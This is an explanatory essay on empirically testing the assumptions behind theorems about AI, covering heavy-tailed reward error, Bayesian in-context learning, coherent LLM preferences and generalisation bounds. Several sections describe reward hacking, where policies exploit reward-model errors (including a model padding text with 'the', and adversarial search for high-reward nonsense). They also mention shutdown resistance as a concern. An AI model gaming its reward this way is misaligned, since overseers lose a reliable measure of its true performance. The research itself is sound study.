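Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, tries to avoid the realizability assumption. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows. For example, the cart could assume that the short road's chance of being on time is somewhere between 0.50 and 0.95 each morning, without modelling why it varies, and that the long road's chance is 0.80. It would then always take the long road and earn 0.80 a day. Always taking the short road would earn more in the original town, 0.905, but only 0.725 in a town where half the mornings are wet. Kosoy and Appel proved that agents can update such hypotheses without later wanting to abandon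 their original plans. Kosoy has since proved regret bounds for some problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain sets of outcomes. These bounds compare the agent with the best worst-case result, so a vague hypothesis gives a weak guarantee. At least one hypothesis must still be true, although it no longer has to describe everything.

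## Testing a theorem's premises on trained models

*Epistemic Traps* treated language models as Bayesian learners, and much of the theory of reward learning assumes that a reward model's errors are well behaved. Developers don't build these properties into a model, so we need experiments to measure how closely a trained model meets these assumptions.

### Designing a premise test

We can rarely observe a premise directly, so we first derive a measurable consequence of it. Suppose a theorem assumes that the delivery cart is equally likely to be on time every morning when it takes the short road. Its on-time rates by that road on wet and dry mornings should then agree, apart from sampling error.

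Before looking at the data, we use the theorem's error bound to decide how large a difference would count as failure. If the conclusion still holds with a difference of 0.05, a difference of 0.02 is harmless even when we have enough data to be sure that it isn't zero. We then take the measurement in the situations the theorem relies on, and write down which differences a pass wouldn't rule out. For example, rates that are equal in wet and dry weather could still differ between quiet and busy roads.

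Failing to detect a difference does not show that a premise holds. With 20 mornings of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the difference could extend 0.24 to either side, so a large effect could go undetected. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) therefore counts two quantities as equal only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies inside a tolerance chosen in advance.

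### Light and heavy tails

Developers often train a language model to maximise a proxy reward minus a penalty on its KL divergence from the base model. The proxy reward can be written as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether the penalty protects V depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

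A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t is t⁻³ for large t. The lognormal distribution, which describes a variable whose logarithm is normally distributed, is also heavy-tailed.

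With the t⁻³ tail, a reward above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. A policy that raises this probability to 1% gains about 15 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A policy that gets rewards above a million once in 100,000 tries gains the same 15 at a divergence of 0.0003. By making rarer and larger rewards more likely, a policy can achieve any gain at an arbitrarily small divergence. With an exponential tail, where the probability of a reward above t is e^(−t), every policy that gains 10 has a divergence of at least 7.6.

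If the true value V is light-tailed, its average under a policy must approach its average under the base model as the KL divergence between the two approaches zero. So when error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

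Light-tailed error allows a better outcome if it is also independent of V. The best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β). Since exp(U/β) is the product of exp(X/β) and exp(V/β), the policy weights outputs by true value just as strongly as it would without error. If V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β shrinks.

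The independence assumption is essential here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true value V is normal with variance 1, and the proxy is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors. They say that the average true value of these outputs tends to 0. It tends to 1, because outputs with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same proxy reward, but it still doesn't grow without bound.

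The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. To test whether training could find one, Kwa and colleagues added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to the reward of a billion-parameter model. They adjusted the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. The model wrote reasonable text at first, but later filled its answers with "the" as the proxy reward passed a billion.

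### Searching for extreme rewards

Kwa and colleagues then tested two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. They compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which settles near 1/a if the tail falls as t^(−a).

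The Pythia model's rewards on random tokens looked normally distributed, and so did Starling's rewards on Llama's text. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's and a Hill estimate that was about 0.20 at the highest values but unstable at lower ones. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the result on Llama's text, because a chat model is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens.

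Random sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the reward. The highest reward it found was only 2.24, for a text whose log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Sampling at random from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's answers, ranked by reward, produces the same divergence and raises the average reward far more.

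This calculation gives us a usable form of the premise, based on how much reward an output adds per nat of divergence. Strictly speaking, no language model has heavy-tailed rewards, because a limited context window allows only finitely many outputs, and one of them has the highest reward. The text above would have needed a reward about 1,335 above Llama's average to gain one unit per nat.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the two reward models are consistent with light-tailed error. Their search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They also measured the tail of the reward U rather than that of the error X, though they expect the two to agree except in unusual cases. They did not test independence, which they think fails in practice. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues published experiments in which strong optimisation of small reward models reduced true quality, which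 shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent.

### Later measurements of tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt, as did a small one they trained. But they also describe an attack called TOMPA, which searches for token sequences directly and finds nonsense with abnormally high rewards. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may therefore still give extreme rewards to text that an optimiser can find.

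Zhang and colleagues also deliberately made their reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Under a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. They were much more stable under Rényi penalties, which penalise large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than KL does. One of these penalties is the logarithm of 1 + χ², so the result fits Laidlaw and colleagues' argument for penalising χ² divergence.

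*Best-of-N* generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that this method uses only the ranking, so stretching or compressing the scores doesn't change which answer it keeps. A test for best-of-N should therefore measure the average true value of the top-ranked answers, not the tail of the reward.

Tail measurements are also easy to get wrong. Zhou measured the *tail index* of toxicity scores, not rewards, for text from four language models. The index is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for those with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, and the fitted curve passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The scores also looked heavy-tailed, with an index of about 0.9 to 1.2, but only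 because they were probabilities squeezed between 0 and 1. After a transformation that removed these limits, the index at the most extreme threshold was between −0.18 and 0.

Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices takes at least 1,570 extreme observations from each model, or about 31,400 prompts if the top 5% count as extreme. Even a precise estimate may not show whether the theorem's premise holds, because a lognormal distribution has a tail index of zero but is heavy-tailed by Kwa and colleagues' definition. In their simulations of best-of-N with lognormal errors, the true value rose and then fell as N grew.

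### Convexity and smoothness in real training runs

Optimisation theory explains why training works by assuming that the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, has a convenient shape. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) measured the quantities that the proofs use. This is a stronger test than checking the assumptions alone, because a proof might still work when its assumptions fail if the inequality it needs holds.

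A loss is *convex* if its graph never dips below any of its tangents. Proofs for convex losses require the slope to point reliably away from the best solution. Tran and colleagues therefore computed a *convexity ratio*. At each step, they used the slope to estimate how much the loss would fall if the model moved straight to the final solution. They then divided the sum of these estimates by the sum of the actual decreases. The ratio is at least 1 for every convex loss; for x², with its minimum at 0, it is 2. A ratio K between 0 and 1 weakens the standard bound by a factor of 1/K, and a negative ratio makes the argument fail.

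Each network was trained with two common optimisers, AdamW and stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGDM), and the endpoint of an earlier run was used as the final solution.

| Training task | Convex between successive steps? | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images | Yes | Above 1 with AdamW, above 0.5 with SGDM |
| BERT on web text | Sometimes | Between 0.1 and 1 |
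| GPT-2 on the Pile, a text collection | Yes | Negative |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet images | No | Too low for the standard argument |

We have to measure a premise where the theorem uses it. When GPT-2 was trained, the loss looked convex from each step to the next, but the proof needs convexity between every step and the final solution, and that premise failed.

Proofs for non-convex losses usually assume *smoothness*, meaning that the slope changes by at most L times the distance moved. The measured values of L stayed bounded, but in many runs they were between a thousand and a million. They also rose when the learning rate η, which scales each step, fell.

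The usual argument for small steps assumes that the smoothness constant L doesn't grow as the learning rate η shrinks. In a typical proof, a step reduces the loss by an amount proportional to η, minus a penalty proportional to Lη², so a small enough η makes the penalty negligible relative to the gain. But if training settles where L is about c/η for some constant c, the penalty is proportional to cη, and reducing η shrinks the gain and the penalty in the same proportion. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues had earlier found this kind of relationship in experiments on smaller tasks. Smoothness measured before training, or at another learning rate, may therefore be a poor guide to the run we care about.

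Tran and colleagues also measured the *update correlation*, the product of each step and the slope where the step lands. They computed the slope from a new batch of data because the optimiser had already used the old batch to choose the step. According to standard proofs, the average should be negative, meaning the loss is still falling in the direction of the step. The average was positive in almost every deep-learning experiment. GPT-2 on the Pile was the exception, but its average also turned positive when they shuffled the data or used a different text collection.

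Yet the networks learned. With the loss x², for example, a step from 1 to −0.9 overshoots the minimum and lands where the slope is −1.8. The correlation is the slope times the step, −1.8 × −1.9, or 3.42, but the loss still falls from 1 to 0.81. Training can therefore succeed when the premise fails, but the standard proofs don't explain why. Similarly, Richens and colleagues' procedure recovered useful world models from agents that violated the premise of their theorem.

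A different theorem, which does not assume smoothness, passed a test on GPT-2. If we multiply each step by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected change in loss equals the expected product of the unscaled step and the slope where the scaled step lands. In the test, the running totals of the two quantities stayed close together.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

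Language models can learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. Many researchers have suggested that this *in-context learning* approximates Bayesian inference. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests this for *exchangeable* data, whose order carries no information, such as flips of a coin with unknown bias.

A Bayesian's predictions must then have the *martingale property*, which means that imagining further data doesn't change them on average. Suppose a Bayesian considers every bias equally likely and sees 7 heads in 10 flips. She gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If she imagines a head, her estimate rises to 9/13, and if she imagines a tail, it falls to 8/13. Weighted by the probabilities of a head and a tail, 2/3 and 1/3, these estimates average 2/3.

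Falck and colleagues gave language models between 20 and 100 observations and sampled up to 200 continuations from each. One statistic compares the average of the first half of the continuations with the average of the second half. Another uses products of successive values, which reflect how uncertain the model is about the bias. They derived how small the violations should be for practical purposes. For example, after 50 flips with 25 heads, a Bayesian's variance for the bias is about 0.005, so an error of that size in the second statistic would be as large as the variance itself. However, they passed a model if its statistics fell within the 95% range for a simulated Bayesian.

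With 50 coin flips and continuations of 25, most models passed, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with continuations of 100. All the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test with normally distributed numbers, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a simple medical task written in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

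The longer test is harder to pass, for two reasons. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each flip will go astray at least once in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations. More data also narrow the range that counts as a pass, from about ±0.028 to ±0.014 for the first statistic. With enough data, any model that is only approximately Bayesian would fail, so the size of a violation is more informative than whether the model passes.

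In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the models aren't exactly Bayesian and measure how much worse this makes their predictions. After 256 coin flips, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were worse than a Bayesian's by an average of 0.020 bits per flip, and those of the 14-billion-parameter version were worse by 0.011 bits. The researchers mixed the models' predictions with 1% of a uniform guess before calculating these figures, to avoid probabilities near zero.

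An excess loss of 0.020 bits is small for prediction, but it is what we would get by giving heads a 58% probability when the correct probability is 50%. Chlon and colleagues also prove a bound that links this excess to how much predictions change when the examples are reordered. At 0.020 bits, the bound allows predictions from two random orderings to differ by a typical 17 percentage points. The models may therefore be close enough to Bayesian for predicting the next item, but not for Falck and colleagues' example of a drug company that asks a model to fill in the missing half of a clinical trial.

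*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) stresses that a model can pass one test of exchangeability and fail another. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.9 if most flips so far were heads, 0.1 if most were tails, and 0.5 if they are tied. It ignores the order of the flips, as a Bayesian would. But after one head it predicts 0.9, while its average prediction after one more flip, sampled from its own prediction, is 0.86, so it lacks the martingale property.

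The martingale test can't be run on some systems. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) explains that the test needs predictions of future data, which a standard model for in-context reinforcement learning doesn't provide. The paper introduces two variants that do, but a result for a variant may not apply to the original model.

### From a sample to a worst case

We checked an agent for corrigibility violations in 3,000 independent runs and found none, which puts the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than about 5%, since (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In general, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. This bound is useful for an average-case premise but can't confirm a worst-case one, because a system with a failure rate of 0.1% would still fail about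 10,000 times in ten million requests.

Sampling is a particularly weak way to check tails. With the t⁻³ tail from earlier, a sample of 16,000 outputs would have only a 0.0016% chance of including a reward above 1,000. We would need about three billion outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. We can extrapolate from the rewards we do see, but only by assuming that the tail keeps its shape beyond the data.

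The limit of 0.1% also applies only to the distribution we sampled. If we generate 1,000 answers and keep the one with the highest reward, the chance that at least one is a failure can be 63%. If the reward model overrates failures, we will pick one whenever one appears. Training on the reward can have the same effect, so a correlation between proxy and true reward measured before training may disappear. We therefore need to repeat the test on the trained policy's outputs, and again whenever further training changes them.

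## Testing whether language models have the coherent preferences that theorems assume

Many arguments about advanced AI assume that a capable agent will act as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. They usually appeal to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem is about preferences between *lotteries*, which give each outcome a known probability, and its premises are four axioms:

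- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. A woman violates this if she can't choose between a job in Paris and one in Rome, and still can't after the Paris salary rises by £100. If she had been indifferent, the extra money would have settled it.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, she prefers tea to juice.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. She violates this if she prefers £100 to £10 and £10 to death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get £100 instead of £10.
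- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which she prefers. Many people violate this by preferring a certain £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. Each option in the second choice is just a one-in-four chance of getting the corresponding option in the first.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

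Experiments can measure how far a model's choices depart from the axioms, but they can't confirm the axioms, which cover infinitely many lotteries. Even 500 outcomes without risk form 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples in which transitivity could fail. Experiments can't refute continuity either, since someone who refuses a one-in-a-million risk might still accept one in a billion. Answers also vary between attempts, so a model that picks an option 51% of the time may have a slight preference or none.

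### How economists measure partial coherence

In the early 1970s the economist Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index for purchases. Suppose a woman buys two kinds of ticket each week, one that pays £5 if Sunday is wet and one that pays £5 if it is dry. Wet and dry Sundays are equally likely. In the first week wet tickets cost £2 and dry ones £1, and she spends £10 on four wet tickets and two dry ones. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she spends £10 on two wet tickets and four dry ones.

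Each week she could have bought the other week's tickets for £8. If more tickets are always better, her first purchase implies that she prefers four wet and two dry, and her second implies the opposite. The contradiction disappears if we count a bundle as rejected only when it costs less than 80% of what she spent. Afriat's index is the largest such fraction that removes every contradiction, so hers is 0.8. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1, but so does anyone whose budget changes while prices stay the same, whatever she buys. A high score is therefore weak evidence of consistency unless the prices made a contradiction possible.

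The index shows whether some utility function fits the purchases, but not whether expected utility does. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021), Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito measure how far choices are from expected utility. Suppose the woman makes only one purchase, and buys more wet tickets than dry when wet tickets cost £1.20 and dry ones £1. There is no other purchase for this one to be inconsistent with, so Afriat's index is 1. But no risk-averse maximiser of expected utility would buy more of the more expensive ticket when both are equally likely to pay.

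Echenique, Imai and Saito's measure, e, is the smallest proportional error in relative beliefs, utilities or perceived prices that would explain her choices. Here e is 0.2, because she would have to believe that wet weather is 1.2 times as likely as dry. For the original two purchases e is 1, because she would have to think wet weather twice as likely as dry in the first week and half as likely in the second. They applied the measure to three large experiments on people and found many participants whose choices fitted some utility function but not expected utility.

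### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Most experiments on language models offer pairs of options instead of a budget. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each model every question ten times and repeated it with the options swapped.

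They then gave each outcome a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair. This is strong evidence of approximate transitivity, although 1% of all triples would still be about 200,000 cycles.

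Mazeika and colleagues also offered models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100. In larger models, a lottery's fitted utility was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. The same was true when models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election.

This is the closest the study comes to testing independence, but the test also assumes that two utility scales match. The fitted utilities get their scale from how random the model's answers are, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's get theirs from choices between lotteries. If the two scales differ, a model could satisfy all four axioms and still fail the test.

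Coherent rankings also don't guarantee the constant discount factor that other theorems assume, including those about self-modifying agents. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and another sum up to 60 months later, its choices fitted a constant discount factor poorly but closely matched a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount rate falls with delay.

### Tests of separate axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) used sets of questions to test language models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and measured the share of decisions that complied. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering scored consistently higher than those that didn't. The paper concludes that models without this step often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

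Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, got better results from twelve models that answered without reasoning. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. For the seven models with public weights, they read the probability of each answer directly from the model's internal scores. For the other five, they mostly estimated it from repeated answers.

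| Property | What the test checks | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the offered labels | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | It ranks three portfolios consistently | 0.857 | 1.000 |
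| Continuity | Its preference reverses somewhere between a better and a worse portfolio | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A clearly inferior third option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Choosing by coin toss would score 0.5 for transitivity here, so even the lowest score is well above chance. The results probably differ from those of Tak and colleagues because of the tasks, since comparing two pairs of numbers is easy. Buchanan and Foster also averaged over both orders of the options before scoring transitivity, which removes one source of inconsistency.

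The names in the table can mislead. "Completeness" here means giving a valid answer, which doesn't show that the model has a preference. The last row is a condition on menus, like Arrow's condition on voting, not von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The portfolio test never mixes two lotteries with a third, so it can't detect the inconsistency in the £3,000 example.

The violations in the last row can be large. A score of 0.122 would result if adding an option that nobody should want changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster argue that the order of preference stays fairly stable but its strength does not, so the instability affects the choice mainly when two options are nearly equal.

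### Preferences that do not act as incentives

If fitted utilities describe a model's preferences, they should predict more than its answers to similar questions. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering freely, for example about which painting to save from a fire, though these answers are still stated choices.

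Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models also work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models in each of four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and government policies. Over the 28 combinations of model and domain, the fitted utilities predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

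The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. In the prompt, Zhou and Ackerman told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. They compared entries written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with entries written for one in the bottom third. Three other language models judged each pair without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect extra effort.

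| Comparison | Share won by the first, ignoring ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-utility outcome against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

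The models could clearly write better when asked, but offering them an outcome they ranked highly made no reliable difference. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason first in the essay task.

One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the promise. A maximiser of expected utility has no reason to work for a reward it thinks is fictional. The last row of the table counts against this explanation, because promising to fund something harmful did reduce quality. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so a learned aversion could produce this effect even if the models didn't believe in the sponsor. The low-utility outcomes were also often small benefits, such as saving one person instead of 1,000, rather than harms.

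Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models available. Whether a measured preference predicts behaviour also depends on the behaviour. In an experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite, preferences did predict advice about donations and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Do the questions create the preferences?

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues changed how they presented the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded them, changed the option labels and placed them after long software-engineering logs. This bears on the objection that the results depend on how researchers word the questions.

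This is a good reply to the objection that the preferences are artefacts of one prompt. But many preferences can reverse even when the correlation is high. If two versions of the questions give normally distributed utilities with a correlation of 0.95, about 10% of pairs still switch order.

Small shifts in utility matter even more for the paper's exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They model the utility of saving N people as a ln N + b, so the exchange rate grows exponentially with the difference in utility. A shift of 0.7a in one country's utilities doubles or halves the rate.

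Changes in context can have larger effects. Tak and colleagues found that prompts describing even mild fear made models refuse every gamble, while compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A model may therefore have fairly coherent preferences within each context but different ones across contexts, and the theorem then doesn't provide a single utility function for all contexts.

Another objection is that a model's choice can depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, noting that GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in either order. Across many models, treating such answers as a 50–50 preference also made the fitted utilities more accurate.

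That evidence shows that order effects need not make the whole ranking meaningless, but it doesn't distinguish indifference from an incomplete preference. To tell them apart, we would have to raise the offer slightly, as with the jobs in Paris and Rome. If GPT-4o still picked whichever option came first when choosing between $3,100 and the car, it would not have been indifferent at $3,000.

Forced choices may also create the preferences they seem to measure, since a model with no view on kayaks still has to answer. Random answers can't explain the results, because they would produce many cycles, and a utility function fitted to them wouldn't predict new choices. But a consistent rule that has nothing to do with values would pass both tests. For example, a program that always picks the option that comes first alphabetically has complete and transitive preferences, and a utility function can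 predict all its choices.

Tak and colleagues partly avoid the problem by allowing "Indifferent" as an answer, but their examples raise a different doubt. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, one model reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### What 94% accuracy supports

Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4% lets us predict how these models will usually answer new questions of the same kind about outcomes in the same domains. It also limits how often their preferences can form cycles. Each triple contains three pairs, and in a cycle the model must disagree with the fitted ranking on at least one of them. If the model disagrees on 5.6% of all pairs, at most 17% of triples can be cycles. Choosing by coin toss would make 25% of triples cycles on average, so counting cycles directly, as Mazeika and colleagues did, is much more informative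 than this limit.

To conclude that a model approximately maximises expected utility, we need the approximate version of the theorem that Kwa hoped for. Part of it is easy to prove. Suppose an agent gives every lottery a value and always picks the lottery with the highest value. Suppose also that the value of any mixture of two lotteries is within ε of the average of their values, weighted by each lottery's probability in the mixture.

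If the outcomes of a lottery are divided into two halves, the lottery's value is within ε of the weighted average of the halves' values. Dividing each half again adds at most another ε to the error, and after log₂ n divisions, rounded up, a lottery over n outcomes is reduced to single outcomes. With 500 outcomes, the value of every lottery is within 9ε of its expected utility, so the agent loses at most 18ε of expected utility by its choice. This result is stable, like Hyers's theorem on additive functions.

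The experiments don't give us this ε, because it has to hold for every mixture and Mazeika and colleagues report an average error over the lotteries they tried. Echenique, Imai and Saito's measure is based on observed choices, but it describes purchases already made and doesn't limit how far the next one may depart from expected utility. None of these papers proves the theorem we need, which would use the rate of violations in a sample of forced choices to bound the errors in new choices between lotteries.

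Even that theorem would cover only stated choices. Arguments about advanced AI depend on the same utilities also guiding what an agent does, such as how hard it works or whether it resists shutdown. Zhou and Ackerman's results are evidence against this link, and raising the accuracy from 94% to 100% would not establish it. A better test would measure preferences from actions. An agent that divides a fixed amount of computing time among several tasks is making purchases in Afriat's sense, so we could vary the time each task takes and calculate Afriat's index from how the agent divides its time.

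## Putting in real values and stating what the theorem shows

Once we have a bound and some idea of how far the assumptions are from true, we can put numbers into the bound. A *vacuous* bound is true but rules out only what we already knew was impossible. Until recently, bounds on how language models perform on new text were vacuous. The newer ones are not, but they still leave much undetermined.

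### Why early bounds for language models were vacuous

A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Older bounds depend on the whole set of functions a network could represent. Neural networks are flexible enough to fit randomly labelled data, so this set includes functions that fit the training data perfectly and fail on new data. A bound that covers the whole set can therefore guarantee very little about the function that training produces. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this problem largely to the immense number of parameters.

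Compression-based bounds depend on the particular model instead. Before seeing the data, we fix a way to write any model as a string of bits. Few models have short descriptions, so it would be a surprising coincidence if one of them fitted many examples by luck. If a model takes C bits to describe and we have m independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error rate on new data ≤ training error rate + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

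Suppose we have ten million documents and a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the last term is about 8.3, or 830 percentage points. At one bit per parameter it is still 2.1. To get it down to 0.1, we would have to describe the whole model in 36 kilobytes.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, came close enough to this to get the first non-vacuous bounds. They trained versions of GPT-2 that could differ from a random starting point in only a limited number of ways, which made the trained models easy to compress. They measured loss in bits per token (a word or part of a word), where lower is better. This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token almost no probability, so they capped it by mixing a small share of random guessing into each prediction.

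| Model | Guaranteed loss, at most | Measured loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 small | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Compressed version | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The ordinary model writes reasonable sentences, but its bound is vacuous. The compressed model has a non-vacuous bound but often writes ungrammatical text.

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as data points, which gave them 1.2 trillion. This let them use models that people deploy, with each weight rounded to 2 bits. For LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 4.28 bits, compared with 14.97 for random guessing, and the model's top guess for the next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version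 fits the text better but has weaker guarantees, of 6.39 bits and 58.3%. In the formula, the smaller model's 14-billion-bit description adds about 6 percentage points to the error bound, and the larger model's 140-billion-bit description adds about 20.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bound by using the fact that a good model's loss varies less from token to token. In its worked example, the training loss is about 2 nats, random guessing would score about 11, and the loss on new tokens exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct token, the guaranteed maximum of 3.8 to 2%, and random guessing to 0.002%. So the bound is far from vacuous, but it still allows the model to do much worse on new text than it did in training.

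### What a non-vacuous bound leaves open

These token-level bounds cover new continuations of text the model has already seen. Lotfi and Kuang's team point out that the bounds do not cover new contexts, but argue that the bounded quantity closely tracks performance on other tasks. They also found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA 2, because training for dialogue made the models more useful as assistants but worse at predicting ordinary text.

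The bounds also limit only the average loss. In the worked example, the loss on a single token is at most about 13 nats after the model's predictions are mixed with random guessing. Being as wrong as possible on one token in a million would therefore raise a model's average loss by only about 0.00001 nats, and a bound with 1.8 nats of slack can't rule out such errors. Finzi and colleagues suggest that it may be more relevant to bound the quality of what a model writes.

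*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds something closer to behaviour, the share of problems a model solves after training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The base model is fixed in advance, so C counts only the bits that describe the change to it. With 10,000 training problems and many attempts at each, the penalty is about 6 percentage points for a 100-bit change and 59 points for a 10,000-bit change. The paper therefore uses a method that can reduce the change to a single adjustable number, and its guarantees came within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

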